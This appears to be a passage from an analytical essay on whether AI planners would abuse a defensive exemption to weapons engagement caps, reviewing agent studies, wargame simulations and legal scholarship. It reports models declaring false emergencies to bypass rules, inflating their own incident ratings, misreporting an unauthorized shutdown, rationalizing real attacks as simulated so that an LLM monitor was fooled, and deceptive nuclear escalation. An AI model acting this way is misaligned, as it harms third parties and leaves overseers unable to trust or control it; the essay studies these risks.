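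Højmark and colleagues studied one training run and mostly short programming tasks, so these percentages do not show how often a weapon would misbehave. A small network that steers an interceptor presumably has no beliefs about its grader. The result matters more for a language model that plans attacks under an engagement cap, because the software that counts engagements resembles a grader. A planner that had learned to satisfy the counter could stay under the cap in every test and still use the exemption freely, since exempt shots do not count toward the cap.

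### A rule with an emergency path

The experiment closest to testing a defensive exemption involves office work. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 open models routine jobs in simulated organizations. Each job ran into a rule that the person who assigned the job could not waive. For example, a payment might need two signatures but have only one.

In many of the tasks, the software also had an emergency option that bypassed the normal check. An internal document set conditions for using it, such as an open incident. The tasks never met those conditions, so a model that used the option was in effect declaring a false emergency.

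Every model did these jobs with and without added pressure, in the form of instructions to finish the job and automated prompts to continue if it stopped. The pressure raised the rate at which models broke rules in internal documents from 32.2 to 43.6 percent. In nearly all of these cases, the rule had already appeared on the model's screen. An AI judge examined 178 runs in which a model had broken a rule only under pressure. The most common method was the emergency path, which models used in 52 of those runs. One model used this path after noting that the documents reserved it for "re-sending a payment the bank returned".

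The 52 runs cannot be used to calculate a rate of misuse, because Lee and colleagues selected the 178 runs for having gone wrong, and not every task had an emergency path. Models also differed widely under pressure, with GLM 5.3 breaking the document rules in 1 percent of runs and gpt-oss-120b in about 90 percent.

Nobody seems to have published a direct test, in which a model under an engagement cap decides whether its own shots are defensive. A planner that had used up its cap before finishing its assigned mission, but could still claim an exemption, would face much the same choice as the office models. But the office software accepted the emergency path without requiring evidence, whereas a weapon could count a shot as defensive only if its radar showed something incoming.

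Models also broke a rule much less often when the user had stated it in the instructions, doing so in only 8.5 percent of runs even under pressure. An army that used such a planner should therefore put the cap and the conditions for the exemption in every order, rather than leave them in a manual for the planner to look up.

Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, tested something closer to a false label. Two AI agents each had a computer security incident to resolve and needed the same help, which went first to the incident with the higher severity rating. Each agent could change its own incident's rating, and agents sometimes raised it above what the facts warranted, which delayed the other agent. Kanchi also tested two safeguards, a fixed-rule monitor and an AI judge. Both blocked every attempt to interfere with the other agent's incident, but neither caught the inflated ratings,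 because agents were authorized to rate their own incidents.

The numbers were small and the setting was not military, but an engagement cap would have the same gap if its software checked only whether a planner was authorized to call a shot defensive, without checking whether the shot was defensive.

In another of Kanchi's experiments, no model interfered with the other agent's work when the menu did not list interference, although the tools allowed it. When the agents were competing and the menu listed interference and stated its payoff, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 runs, while two newer Claude models never did in 100 runs. A planner's menu that offered "engage as defensive (does not count toward the cap)" would also state the payoff.

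"Defense" is an ambiguous word even among lawyers, and vague wording would make the exemption easier to misuse. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) gave models a goal and an ambiguous instruction that conflicted with it. The stronger models could spot the ambiguity and use it to pursue the goal.

A model may also misreport what it did. In one episode from *The Agent Knew* (2026), a model shut down a computing cluster without authorization, asked for permission afterward and was refused. It then reported that it had not shut the cluster down. A planner's account is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether its shots were defensive.

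### Evidence explained away

A planner could also apply the exemption correctly to facts it had misread. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real companies' systems. The models were doing hacking exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them real access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

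Throughout the incident, the model wrote that it was in a simulation. If that had been true, the upload would have harmed nobody, so the claim served to justify the upload, as calling a strike defensive would serve to justify the strike.

The model could read the evidence correctly. When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of computer output from the incident by itself, the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged such evidence in about 1 percent of its actions. Anthropic then replayed a moment just before the model committed to the upload, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. With those signs, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but it went ahead in roughly 45 percent, about as often as without them.

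Only a flat statement that the target was on the public internet reliably stopped the upload, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to do it in 22 percent of replays. Reminders about which systems were in scope quickly lost their effect. The model stopped 90 percent of the time right after a reminder, but only 40 percent of the time three steps later.

In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the exercise covered it. When a notice on the company's system said that access was forbidden, the share of replays in which the model touched the system fell from about 69 to 23 percent. With an explicit note from the operator, it fell to zero. This suggests that explicitly telling a weapon's planner that "no attack is under way" could work much better than leaving it to infer this from the evidence.

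Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. One monitor, a language model, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the targets were simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. An auditor of defensive strikes should likewise look at the sensor data before reading the planner's explanation, or not read the explanation at all.

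These incidents support only limited conclusions. The models had orders to attack something, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done. Its newer models also took severely harmful actions less often in a simulated version of the hacking exercise. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. Those rates are hard to interpret because the newer models acted harmfully only after writing, correctly, that the setting was simulated.

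The cause of the biased reasoning is also uncertain. Mild forms of it appeared in roughly 2 to 4 percent of training episodes, including cases where a model found a loophole in its instructions. The rate did not rise as training went on, which is some evidence that reward training was not teaching the models to reason this way.

Several of the models had little alternative but to continue. One, an internal research model, lost its original target when the exercise shut down the machine. In replays where Anthropic gave it a command to end the task without penalty, it used the command every time within four steps of losing the target. A weapons planner should have a similar way to report that it cannot finish a mission within the cap.

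### Simulated wars

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulated crises in which language models ran countries. In each run, eight copies of the same model led eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade deals to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated in some runs.

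In one run GPT-3.5, playing a country called Red, launched a full nuclear attack on Purple, which had just acquired nuclear capabilities. It wrote that this would "neutralize their nuclear threat and establish Red's dominance in the region". Israel made a similar argument about removing a nuclear threat when it bombed the Osirak reactor, but establishing regional dominance has nothing to do with defense. A planner that had learned what lawyers look for might have mentioned only the nuclear threat.

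Nuclear attacks were rare, at about 0.2 percent of GPT-3.5's actions in a scenario with no initial conflict, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one. These models are long out of date, and newer ones escalated readily in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), which ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in most of its games, from 64 percent for GPT-5.2 to 86 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. The models could make concessions or surrender, but none ever did.

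Each turn, the models announced what they would do and then secretly chose an action. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time. At middle levels, it went further than it had announced 70 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 once described a wave of nuclear strikes as "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater". (The simulation included random accidents, and one of them then turned the strikes into all-out nuclear war.)

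The models also used accidents to their advantage. After one accidental escalation, Claude reasoned that the accident might "provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". Similarly, officials who already wanted authority to fight used a real mistake in the Gulf of Tonkin.

In every game about a shift in power between the two countries, models produced the argument that they had to act before the balance changed. This resembles the last-window argument for self-defense, but at least some of the scenarios included the statement that the opportunity might not come again. The models were also playing to win, and neither study limited them to self-defense, so there was no exemption to misuse. Both studies show how easily a language model can generate respectable reasons for escalating.

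*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapts the simulation by Rivera and colleagues to measure the legal and moral risks in how models choose targets. Adding an engagement cap with a defensive exemption to a simulation like that would be an easy way to run the missing test of whether models exploit the exemption.

### Letting a machine decide that an attack has begun

*Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force*, by the law professor Ashley Deeks (2018), begins with a hypothetical from a *New York Times* blog. Estonian and Russian patrols meet on the border, each accompanied by an armed robot. An Estonian soldier trips and his rifle goes off, and the Russian robot records the shots. If the robot classified them as an attack and returned fire, Russia would have used force against a state that had not attacked it.

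Governments may still want machines to make such decisions. Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, note that machine learning can quickly make sense of vast amounts of data, though they open with the warning "one bad algorithm and you're at war". UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*, a summary of Deeks's later paper "Delegating War Initiation to Machines", explains that wars may become so fast that states need machines to make split-second decisions to repel or carry out attacks.

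The UN Charter does not require a person to be the one who detects an armed attack. International law also gives little guidance on how carefully a state must check that one has begun. Deeks argues that, at a minimum, a state must act in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way. By that standard, a state could base a claim of self-defense on a machine's judgment if it had good reason to trust the machine.

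To show that it reasonably relied on the machine's report of an attack, the state would probably have to know how often the machine raises false alarms when real attacks are rare. It would also need to know how the developers scored the machine in training. If they rewarded it for shots that fell under the defensive exemption, its report would be weak evidence of an attack, and relying on it would be hard to call reasonable.

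The standard should also depend on what the state does with the machine's judgment. If a missile is seconds from a ship, no one has time to check, and a mistaken interception usually does limited harm unless the object is an aircraft with people on board. Bombing the base that supposedly launched the missile can almost always wait for a person to look at the evidence. A machine could have concluded in seconds, as President Johnson wrongly did, that a second attack had taken place in the Gulf of Tonkin, leaving no time for a commander to report his doubts.

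The law is less clear when a careful state mistakenly concludes that it is under attack and fires. The state would have met Deeks's standard of care, but under the narrow reading of Article 51 it would have had no right of self-defense, because no armed attack had occurred. A fair solution would be to excuse the state for the shot but have it pay for the damage. The excuse should end once the government learns that its system reports attacks that did not happen.

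A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, including what they do with robots, so in the border example Russia would answer to Estonia. It is harder to hold any one person responsible. The soldiers on patrol did not choose to fire, and the engineers who designed the scoring may never have imagined a soldier tripping in the snow. Criminal law generally requires intent or knowledge, or sometimes recklessness, and it is possible that nobody in a case like this had any of them.

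In the United States, the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and presidents have long claimed the power to repel sudden attacks. A machine that mistook an accident for an attack could start the fighting before Congress or the president had made any decision. Deeks urges Congress to pass laws ensuring strong oversight of AI in decisions to use force.

A useful rule would make a named official responsible for letting a system decide that an attack has begun. The Pentagon's senior review already does something like this, but it exempts supervised weapons for local defense, which are among the most likely to have to make that decision.
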